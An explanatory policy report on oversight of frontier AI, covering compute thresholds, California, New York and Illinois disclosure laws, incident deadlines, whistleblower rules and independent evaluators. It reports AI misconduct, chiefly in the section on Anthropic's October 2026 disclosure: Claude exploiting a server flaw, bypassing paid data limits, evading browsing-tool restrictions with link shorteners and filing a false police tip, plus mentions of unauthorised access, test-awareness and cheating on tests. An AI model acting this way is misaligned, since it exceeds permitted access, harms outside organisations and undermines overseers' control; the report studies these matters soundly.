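# Oversight institutions for powerful AI: how they would work, what they cost and whether they create jobs

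## Why powerful AI is said to need outside checks

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They can write software, answer scientific questions and operate other programs with little help. The company that trains a frontier model, called its developer, also decides when and how to release it. Oversight institutions are the rules and bodies that give people outside the company a part in that decision. Proposals from governments, researchers and several developers range from a duty to publish test results to a public agency that could take a model off the market.

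Laws need a more exact term than "most capable", and most lawmakers have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary codes by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the European Union applies its heaviest duties from 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is 10²⁶, and it covers only developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above the higher threshold and about fifteen between the two. Compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter California bill in 2024 partly on the grounds that a smaller, specialised model might prove as dangerous as a giant one.

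Few companies develop powerful AI because training it is expensive. Six companies signed the voluntary AI safety accord that the White House published in September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). China also has developers, including DeepSeek, whose R1 model showed that a strong system could come from a much cheaper final training run.

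### The four risks

Most proposals concern catastrophic risk, which California's law, SB 53, defines as a foreseeable risk that one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. In its June regulatory framework, Anthropic (2026) names four sources of such risk: biological weapons, cyberattack, loss of control, and automated AI research. OpenAI published a blueprint the same month with nearly the same list, adding chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Khan (2026) goes through the blueprint clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

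One fear is that AI models will reduce the skill needed for a biological attack. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, says that the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make it cheaper to develop a dangerous virus. There is a similar concern about cyberattacks, with much firmer evidence. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can use such a list to repair software, but attackers can also use it to break in. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an article on the scientist's warnings to policymakers, recounts that a group allegedly backed by the Chinese state used an Anthropic coding tool in attacks in late 2025.

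Loss of control means that a system acts in ways its developer did not intend and cannot readily stop. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) reports that small cases already exist, in which models have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It is hard to say how far such cases point to larger ones, because there is no accepted way to measure the risk and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. Automated research differs from the other three risks in that it mainly makes them worse. AI already writes most of the code at the major AI companies. If it came to design its own successors with little human direction (recursive self-improvement), new abilities could arrive faster than anyone could test for them. Automated research is also not among the risks that CSIS found in common across the American state bills.

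So the evidence is stronger for some of the four than for others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* describes the real-world evidence on catastrophic risks as limited, with most of what is known coming from capability tests and expert judgement. The list is also narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also covers fraud, manipulation, unreliable systems and disrupted labour markets, and the EU's code of practice adds threats to fundamental rights. Khan thinks the narrow focus is defensible, because it covers the catastrophic risks, and also convenient for OpenAI, because it leaves out the everyday harms that cost a product business money to prevent.

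### Checks and balances

The idea that one power should restrain another comes from constitutional theory. Montesquieu argued in 1748 for dividing the power to make laws, to carry them out and to judge disputes under them. A division on paper may not last, however, because an ambitious branch can gradually take over the others' powers. Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), an essay defending the proposed United States Constitution, therefore argues for giving the people who run each branch both the legal means to resist the others and a personal motive for doing so: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." For example, a president can veto a bill, and has a motive to do so when the bill would weaken the presidency.

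Madison also argued in the essay that the members of one branch should have as little say as possible in choosing the members of another, and should not depend on them for their pay. Judges who relied on the legislature for their salaries, he wrote, would be independent in name only. The same would be true of a safety inspector picked and paid by the AI company under inspection. Madison also distrusted an absolute veto, because its holder might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Anyone who wants an agency with blocking power (the legal authority to forbid or reverse a release) has to address both problems.

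An AI developer typically writes its own safety framework (an account of how it tests for serious risks and what it does about them), applies it, and judges whether it has complied, so it acts as legislature, executive and court. The state can compel the developer, but an agency that oversees AI could abuse its position too. Madison warned that a government able to control the governed must then be made to control itself. AI may make that warning more pressing. The economist Roger Myerson argues in *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that by cutting the cost of administration, AI could leave larger organisations in the hands of fewer people and so weaken political institutions.

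The third holder is the AI system itself, once it acts without a person approving each step. *Why AI Needs a Separation of Powers* (Mann, 2026) describes a single algorithm that sets the rules for its own operation, carries them out and decides whether the results are acceptable. The constitutional remedy would be to assign at least one of those tasks elsewhere, for example to a person or to a separate monitor that can halt the system. The analogy is weaker here because Madison could count on officials to defend their own powers, knowing roughly what officials want, while nobody can yet count on a second AI system to restrain the first. The motive for restraint therefore has to come from the people who run the monitor.

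### Why a developer's own incentives may fall short

Developers have reasons to be careful, because customers stop using products that harm them and courts award damages. The economic argument for oversight is that these reasons are too weak when the possible harm is very large, when outsiders cannot foresee it, or when rivals are close behind.

Take the size of the harm first, with invented figures. A release would earn its developer $2 billion and carries a 1 per cent chance of doing $500 billion of damage to people who never bought the product. The expected damage is $5 billion. For society this is a bad bargain unless users gain at least $3 billion beyond what they pay. But a company worth $100 billion cannot lose more than $100 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it comes out ahead by releasing. Economists call harm of this kind, which falls on third parties,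 an externality. Liability law reduces it and cannot remove it where the damage exceeds everything the company owns. (Benefits spill over too. A developer does not collect all the good that a medical discovery does, and the people whom a delay would hurt have no more say in the matter than the possible victims.)

Hidden information makes this worse. A hospital that buys an AI system cannot judge what the developer's tests found, and Ziosi and colleagues note that frontier companies hold much of the relevant expertise. Careful developers therefore have trouble proving their care, careless ones can publish the same assurances, and buyers who cannot tell them apart have little reason to pay more for safety. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing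 for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Some of the other four may have done such testing without reporting it, but outsiders had no way to know.

Competition can also push developers to release AI systems too early. Two developers might each accept three more months of testing if the other did the same. But a developer that waits alone loses customers and staff to its rival, so both release early, even though both would have preferred not to. Madison hoped that rival interests would check each other, but his branches of government could block one another's actions, while competing companies can only push one another to move faster. A rule that binds both developers removes the disadvantage of waiting, at least within the country that makes it. OpenAI's blueprint accepts much of this argument. It predicts that AI-accelerated development will increase competitive pressure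 among developers and nations, and holds that no single lab or company should decide the pace.

### The case against new oversight

None of this proves that a regulator would do better. The oldest objection, which goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that officials seldom have the knowledge that complicated trade-offs require, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, takes this objection seriously in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, although he now favours binding regulation. He pairs it with the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. He says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that models might one day help to make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then would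 probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important risks.

Khan points out that there are still no agreed ways to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that OpenAI's blueprint doesn't define "severe risk" even though several duties depend on it. Definitions can take years even in an established field. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report. A bad definition can also stay in use once companies have built their compliance departments around it.

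A second argument is that existing law already covers most of what people worry about. *Picking the Right Policy Solutions for AI Concerns* (2024), from ITIF, a think tank wary of technology regulation, reviews 28 common concerns and concludes that most do not need rules specific to AI. In aviation, for example, *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, a study from CSET at Georgetown University, found that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can generally already govern AI in aircraft and air traffic control, though it would have to update its methods for software assurance, testing and pilot licensing. Because the FAA has experience with cockpits, it is better placed than a new AI office would be to judge AI systems used in them.

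One reply, made in Brookings' *As technology races forward*, is that recent Supreme Court decisions have narrowed what American agencies can do under broad, older mandates such as protecting the "public interest". Another is that existing agencies mostly govern particular uses of AI. The FAA can keep a model out of the cockpit, for example, but it has no authority when someone asks the same model for help with a virus.

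The most thorough objection is to the view of AI behind the proposals. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can keep under control without drastic intervention. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because organisations adopt new methods slowly, and they favour working on resilience, the capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if it never arrives. A Hoover Institution working paper gives similar advice on the grounds that compliance with AI limits is harder to verify than with earlier controls on dual-use technology, that countries will comply when it suits them, and that the benefits of AI make long restraint unpopular. Myerson thinks that safety standards could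 rise without formal regulation.

The slow-adoption argument is weaker against cyberattack than against most other risks, because criminals can adopt AI without a procurement process. The strength of the information argument depends on what a rule demands. It is a strong objection to a law that prescribes how to build a safe model, but it barely applies to one that makes developers reveal what they know, because disclosure supplies the knowledge that Hayek's followers say is missing. Ziosi and colleagues defend California's law on this ground. Amodei says that Anthropic backed disclosure first for the same reason, and that the cyber evidence of 2026 justifies going further. The case for detailed rules on loss of control, where measurement is poorest, remains much weaker than the case for finding out more.

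### Five functions of oversight

Amodei's preferred model is the FAA, and aircraft certification is a useful example of how to break any oversight scheme into its parts. Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, somebody has to do five things.

1. Set a standard. The FAA publishes airworthiness rules that say, for instance, what loads a structure must bear.
2. Gather information. The manufacturer submits drawings, calculations and test results, and later reports failures in service.
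3. Examine. FAA engineers and test pilots check the evidence and the aircraft, with some of the work delegated to the manufacturer's own staff.
4. Decide. The FAA grants a type certificate or withholds it.
5. Review the decision. A manufacturer can appeal against a refusal, and the FAA can reverse an approval. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, two years after certifying it, when two crashes had killed 346 people.

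Proposals for AI differ mainly in who does each of these jobs. In Anthropic's proposal, the developer tests its models and publishes the results, an independent evaluator with no financial stake in the company examines them, an agency decides whether to seek a remedy, and courts can review what the agency does. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, would do the examination but could not block a release, so the developer would still make that decision. A scheme can also do one job well and fail at another. Under the same blueprint, an outside auditor would check each year that a developer follows its own safety framework, so a developer could pass the audit even if its framework were weak.

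The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers agree on how to test a wing, but there is no similar agreement on how to test an AI model. A model can also do damage before its release if thieves copy it or its developer uses it internally, whereas an airliner in a hangar endangers almost nobody. For that reason, Anthropic wants developers to report on some models that they use only internally. Amodei applies the analogy only to the current stage of the technology.

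### The position in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that make large developers disclose their safety practices, and since August the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Federal testing in the United States remains voluntary, under agreements between CAISI and five companies. The six signatories of the White House accord have also promised to hire outside auditors by 31 December, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress that would let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law.

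## What developers must test, publish and report

Disclosure has got further into law than any other part of AI oversight. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) announced California's act in September 2025, and the act took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The reasoning behind SB 53 comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom requested after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The report found that developers had no common norms about what to reveal, and recommended more published information, a system for reporting harm after release, and protection for employees who raise concerns.

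### Who has to disclose

SB 53 applies to any "frontier developer" that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the count includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training that rewards good answers). Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller ones must publish a short report with each model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The final RAISE text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has the same thresholds and applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York.

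The EU uses compute thresholds and has no revenue test. Its basic duties, on technical documentation and copyright, start at 10²³ operations, and the heavier ones start at 10²⁵. According to CSIS, the European AI Office can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, which triggers the heavier duties. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a threshold that combines more than 10²⁵ operations with either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly spending on AI research and development.

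A standard rule of thumb gives the compute of a training run:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it processes in training. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, or about six in total. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

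| Scheme | Compute threshold | Money test | The example model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Above 10²⁶ | Over $500 million revenue for the full duties | Outside |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Above 10²⁶ | Same as California | Outside |
| EU AI Act | 10²³ for basic duties, 10²⁵ for heavier ones | None | Inside, with the heavier duties |
| Anthropic's proposal | Above 10²⁵ | Over $500 million AI revenue or $1 billion AI research spending | Inside, if the developer meets the money test |

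To bring this model under California's law, SB 53, its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens or add 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, which is nearly twice the compute of the original run. An outsider could estimate the larger training run from published figures but would have trouble detecting the added reinforcement learning. The three models that Epoch AI placed above 10²⁶ operations in May were Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. CSIS concluded from this that SB 53 would in practice reach only xAI and OpenAI. These are outside estimates, and newer models may well have passed the threshold since.

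A developer's duties can depend as much on the financial test as on the compute test. In California, a start-up with $2 billion from investors, no product on sale and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would have only the light duties, because it has no revenue. Anthropic's spending test would cover it.

As training methods improve, developers can reach the same abilities with less computation, so a fixed threshold misses more dangerous models. Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations to reach today, and that better methods halve the requirement every year (the rate is invented). Next year a newcomer could reach it with 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations and stay outside California's law. After four years it would take 9.4 × 10²⁴, which is under the EU's threshold too. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, can also produce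 dangerous models below the thresholds. New York's legislators removed an earlier provision that tested distilled models separately, and CSIS points out that it would have missed small, powerful models made in other ways. Some models above 10²⁶ operations may also turn out to be harmless, but their developers would still have to file reports.

Somebody therefore has to keep the definition up to date. The European AI Office can do this directly by designating models. California's legislators removed a similar power from the Attorney General while amending SB 53. The state's Department of Technology now recommends changes each year, which the legislature may ignore. Anthropic suggests eventually moving to a threshold based on what models can do. That would track the danger better, but a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the testing rules applied, whereas it can calculate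 compute before training starts. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "imperfect but necessary" and advise lawmakers to be ready to change what the thresholds measure as well as the numbers.

### Safety frameworks

Both state laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, but neither lists the tests it must run. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the level of ability at which the developer would consider a model potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, and the security of its model weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy). For biological weapons, a developer might decide that the danger begins when a model gives a novice substantial help. It would compare how far novices get with and without the model, add filters, and then pay people to try to bypass them.

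Another developer could choose a much laxer threshold and still comply. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the bill sets no particular standards and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage the risks. New York requires slightly more, because a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, rather than how it "approaches" them, as in California. The EU's act requires developers to evaluate the model, though most of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic would require developers to run tests in each of its four risk categories and publish a summary of the results.

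A published framework has legal force in California, where the Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. This is a clever way to make promises binding when legislators don't know what good testing looks like, but it also encourages developers to be vague, because vague promises are harder to break. A developer can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine is small, at 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company in the "large" class. The bill set the maximum at $10 million before its sponsors narrowed it to meet objections. New York allows $3 million for repeat violations, and Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with repetition and with global revenue.

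Anthropic also proposes that the framework name the corporate officer primarily accountable for carrying it out, and that the company certify its compliance each year. In a large company, the blame for a skipped test can spread over so many people that nobody has to answer for it. SB 53 does not require such an officer, only "internal governance practices". The RAISE Act requires each large developer to name three contacts for the state's inquiries, which is useful for a regulator, but those contacts have much less responsibility than an accountable officer would.

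### Reports to the public and to the state

A developer that releases a frontier model in California must publish a transparency report before or at release. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card, which developers already tend to publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025), for example, covers the model's safeguards, its behaviour when it works autonomously, its tendency to cheat on tests by taking shortcuts, and its potential to help someone make weapons. Because the report can appear on the day of release, outsiders may have no chance to object beforehand.

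New York and California require no public report on a model that only the developer's own staff use, because both laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of the risk from internal use, by default every three months. A Californian developer can choose another reasonable schedule, but in New York the state's office must agree to a different one. The original Californian bill would have made these assessments public. Keeping them confidential leaves a large gap in what citizens can know about automated AI research, because a model that helps to design its successors does that work inside the company.

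A system card describes one model at one moment. To show how a developer's overall risk changes over time, Anthropic wants developers to publish a risk report at least every six months, covering every model they offer to customers and any substantially riskier models they use internally. The report would set out which threats the developer is tracking, what it does about each, and how much risk remains. Anthropic says that someone who reads only the public version should reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk as someone with all the company's information.

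Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* argued that its models from that summer posed no significant risk of sabotage, which it defined as autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It did not cover harm that people cause on purpose. Developers have a stake in what such reports conclude, and finding a weak step in the argument takes an expert with time and access.

Both state laws let developers redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security, if they describe what they removed as fully as they safely can and keep the unredacted version for five years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that in Europe, comparable information about a model goes directly to regulators. A regulator can receive details that would be unsafe to publish, but researchers, customers and journalists cannot check whether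 the regulator has understood them.

### Incident deadlines

After an accident, the time limits vary a good deal:

- In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services.
- In New York it has 72 hours, starting when it determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to believe so reasonably.
- Both states shorten this to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the report then goes to a suitable authority such as the police.
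- The EU's code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment.
- Anthropic proposes 15 days, from discovery or from the point of reasonable belief.

The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline. Under both state laws, the theft of model weights or a loss of control is an incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model's weights and did nothing visible with them, neither law would require an incident report. Anthropic's proposal would require a report for the theft alone.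 According to the Californian committee, legislators limited some categories to incidents that result in actual harm as a concession to the bill's opponents.

Both states exempt incident reports from public records laws. The public will get yearly summaries without names, from January 2027 in California and January 2028 in New York.

### Who may speak out

All these documents come from the company, so employees are often the only people who can tell when one is wrong. SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and show the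 disclosures to directors every quarter, except any director the employee has accused. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

The weak point of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees a colleague skip a required test can still use California's general whistleblower law, because skipping the test may break SB 53. But if the engineer sees a danger that breaks no law, SB 53's special protection does not apply. Legislators also removed contractors from the protection, although Anthropic's proposal includes them. New York's law has no whistleblower section. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute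 Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the section was cut from the final text along with outside audits. CSIS calls that a missed opportunity, since such protection costs little and works well. In the EU, a general directive already sets quite strict rules for protecting whistleblowers.

### The developer's own decision to release

Developers can also hold back a model when no law requires it. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company, but the developer makes the decision. For example, a developer could cancel a release after tests show that the finished model deceives users more often than the previous one did.

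OpenAI gave up a planned product because of model behaviour that many customers might never have noticed, even though delays in this market help its rivals. This is evidence that internal safety tests are not only for show. It also suggests that alignment tests can detect at least some faults before release.

Still, the developer would have written the standard, run the tests and judged the result. An outsider who wanted to rely on the process would need to know the pass mark, how close earlier models came to failing, and how often managers had overruled the testers. Outsiders may hear about a cancelled release, but they can't tell a lenient approval from a well-founded one. SB 53 requires a transparency report only when a developer deploys a model, so shelving one creates no duty to publish the tests. If the developer's staff kept using the model internally, the state would receive a confidential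 summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from that use. A company that holds back one model under its own rules can also change those rules before the next.

### Anthropic's disclosure of October 2026

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described improper actions its Claude models had taken on real websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

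One case became public in more detail because the affected organisation spoke publicly about it. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that involved inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about a killing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the submission was marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the event and two days before the company's report, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the police complained about the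 delay.

California's law would probably not have required Anthropic to report the false tip. Nobody was hurt, no catastrophic risk had come about, and the model had not deceived its developer to escape control. It is also unclear whether Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, fast models, passes the compute threshold. Anthropic's proposed definition of an incident would not have covered the case either. People learned of it because the company chose to publish, and the company also had some choice about what to disclose. It withheld the organisations' names and some details, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those are good reasons, but readers have to take Anthropic's word that the impact was minimal.

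A stricter deadline would not necessarily have helped, because the deadline runs from when the developer learns of an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published a month earlier, describes one that the company found only after seven months. In July, Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it in August, partly because they were preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

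Widening the definition of an incident to cover every mistaken form could overwhelm a small state office with trivial reports, and might discourage developers from searching their logs at all. A narrower remedy would be to require developers to promptly tell any organisation whose systems their model has misused. Neither state law nor Anthropic's proposal includes that duty, though Anthropic did notify each agency involved in this case. It also began changing its training. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut off live web access for internal evaluations. Anthropic made that decision itself, though publicity may have contributed to it.

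### What disclosure cannot do

A developer could publish a report that its new model carries a serious risk of catastrophe, release the model the same day, and still comply with SB 53, as long as its own framework allowed the release. The law gives customers, investors and courts information they can act on, but it does not let any official forbid the release. New York goes further by barring large developers from operating there without a current disclosure statement, but that statement covers the developer's owners and contacts, not the safety of its models.

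Under disclosure rules, regulators also have trouble establishing whether a report is true. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. To win a case, the Attorney General would need evidence from inside the company, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a summary. New York's rules may grow stronger, because the RAISE Act gives rulemaking authority to a new office in the Department of Financial Services (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*) and allows that office to consider further reporting requirements.

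Even an honest report covers only what the developer looked for, and the missed transcripts show how easily a willing company can overlook something. Anthropic acknowledges in its own framework that transparency alone is not sufficient and that "self-assessment is not enough". An earlier version of California's bill would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement, and the final law only requires developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Illinois kept a requirement that developers hire outside evaluators.

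## Independent evaluators: who licenses, pays and chooses them

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York because it requires large developers to retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer if that is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their processes work. How much an audit demonstrates depends a good deal on the auditor, and in Illinois the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

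### Compliance audits and tests of the model

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework that before each release, staff will measure how much the model helps a novice grow a dangerous virus, and a named executive will approve the result. A compliance auditor asks for the test records, compares their dates with the release date, interviews the executive and looks for skipped steps, all of which can be done without using the model. A model evaluator gets access to the model and runs the experiment, or a better one, and can do so without knowing whether the executive approved the developer's result.

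Illinois requires a compliance audit, and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the version one chamber sent to the other) sets out the terms. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying and note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor's report covers whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, and the state of its internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

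Cooley expects these audits to involve difficult judgements about model safety and whether safeguards are effective. To some extent they will, because an auditor checking that a developer applies its safeguards has to decide what counts as applying them. But a developer with a weak framework could still pass, as it could under OpenAI's blueprint.

An adequacy assessment is meant to close that gap by checking whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable if the developer followed it. The assessor needs both company records and tests of the model. The main federal bill would require such an assessment for the largest developers.

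Examinations also differ in depth. AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of frontier developers, sorts audits into four assurance levels. At the lowest, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and rely heavily on what the developer gives them. Higher levels add access and reduce that reliance. At the fourth, auditors verify continuously, using methods meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive them. The scale is useful because the value of a finding of "no serious deficiency" depends on how thoroughly the auditors looked. Illinois does not require a particular level, and an auditor who visits once a year and may not take notes would probably be near the bottom.

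### Regulatory markets

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea of licensing private bodies to oversee AI. *Regulatory Markets*, which she wrote with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, sets it out. In this scheme, the government sets a target outcome, such as a maximum rate of some harm, and licenses several private regulators, which each work out their own methods. Developers must buy oversight from one of them but can choose which, so the regulators compete on price and technique. The government monitors the results and withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients miss the target. Officials need to know what outcome they want and whether they are getting it, but not how to test a model. This directly answers the Hayekian objection that officials lack the knowledge to write good technical rules.

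In the writer Dean Ball's version, "private governance", developers opt in, and those who meet the private body's standard gain protection from lawsuits over what users do with their models. According to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a critical essay in AI Frontiers, the nonprofit Fathom turned Ball's proposal into model legislation. The legislation's licensed bodies are called independent verification organizations, or IVOs. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* says companies opt in to earn "a trusted signal" and legal clarity.

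The change from a compulsory to a voluntary scheme matters more than the change of name. Under a voluntary scheme, careless developers can stay out, and careful ones have the most to gain from a certificate. Legal protection may tempt careless developers to take part, but it also weakens the courts' power over them. If the IVO is lax, the public then loses one check on those developers and gains very little in return.

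Both versions have trouble with rare disasters. Judging regulators by outcomes works well for frequent harms, such as food poisoning, because there are soon enough cases to identify the regulators who are doing badly. Suppose instead that two AI verifiers each oversee five developers for ten years. Each of the strict verifier's clients has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and each of the lax verifier's clients has a 1 in 1,000 chance (the figures are invented). The chance that the lax verifier's clients cause no catastrophe in the decade is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95 per cent. For the strict verifier it is 99.5 per cent. The government would very probably see no catastrophe under either verifier, although one group of clients was ten times as dangerous as the other. Reports of smaller incidents would help, but mostly the government would have to judge the verifiers' methods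 in advance, which takes much of the expertise that the design was supposed to let it do without.

### One evaluation from licence to verdict

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, deals with this by licensing methods. The House referred it to committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) is detailed enough for a reader to follow an evaluation from start to finish.

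An organisation that wants to be an IVO applies to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. It submits a plan that sets out its benchmarks and methods, how it will prescribe corrections and check that developers make them, how it will keep up with the technology, and who will do the work. The Under Secretary may license the organisation only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

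Any "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the previous three years, must choose and retain a licensed IVO. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that about five companies are in this tier. Companies in the tier below, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, need only a yearly compliance audit, which very large developers must also have.

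The IVO can then ask for unredacted documents, records, staff, systems and anything else reasonably necessary, including material on models that only the developer's employees use. The developer may impose security rules, but they must be narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report must describe any material limit on its access. These terms are considerably better for an evaluator than those in Illinois. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime and data-sharing requirements" in an earlier draft.

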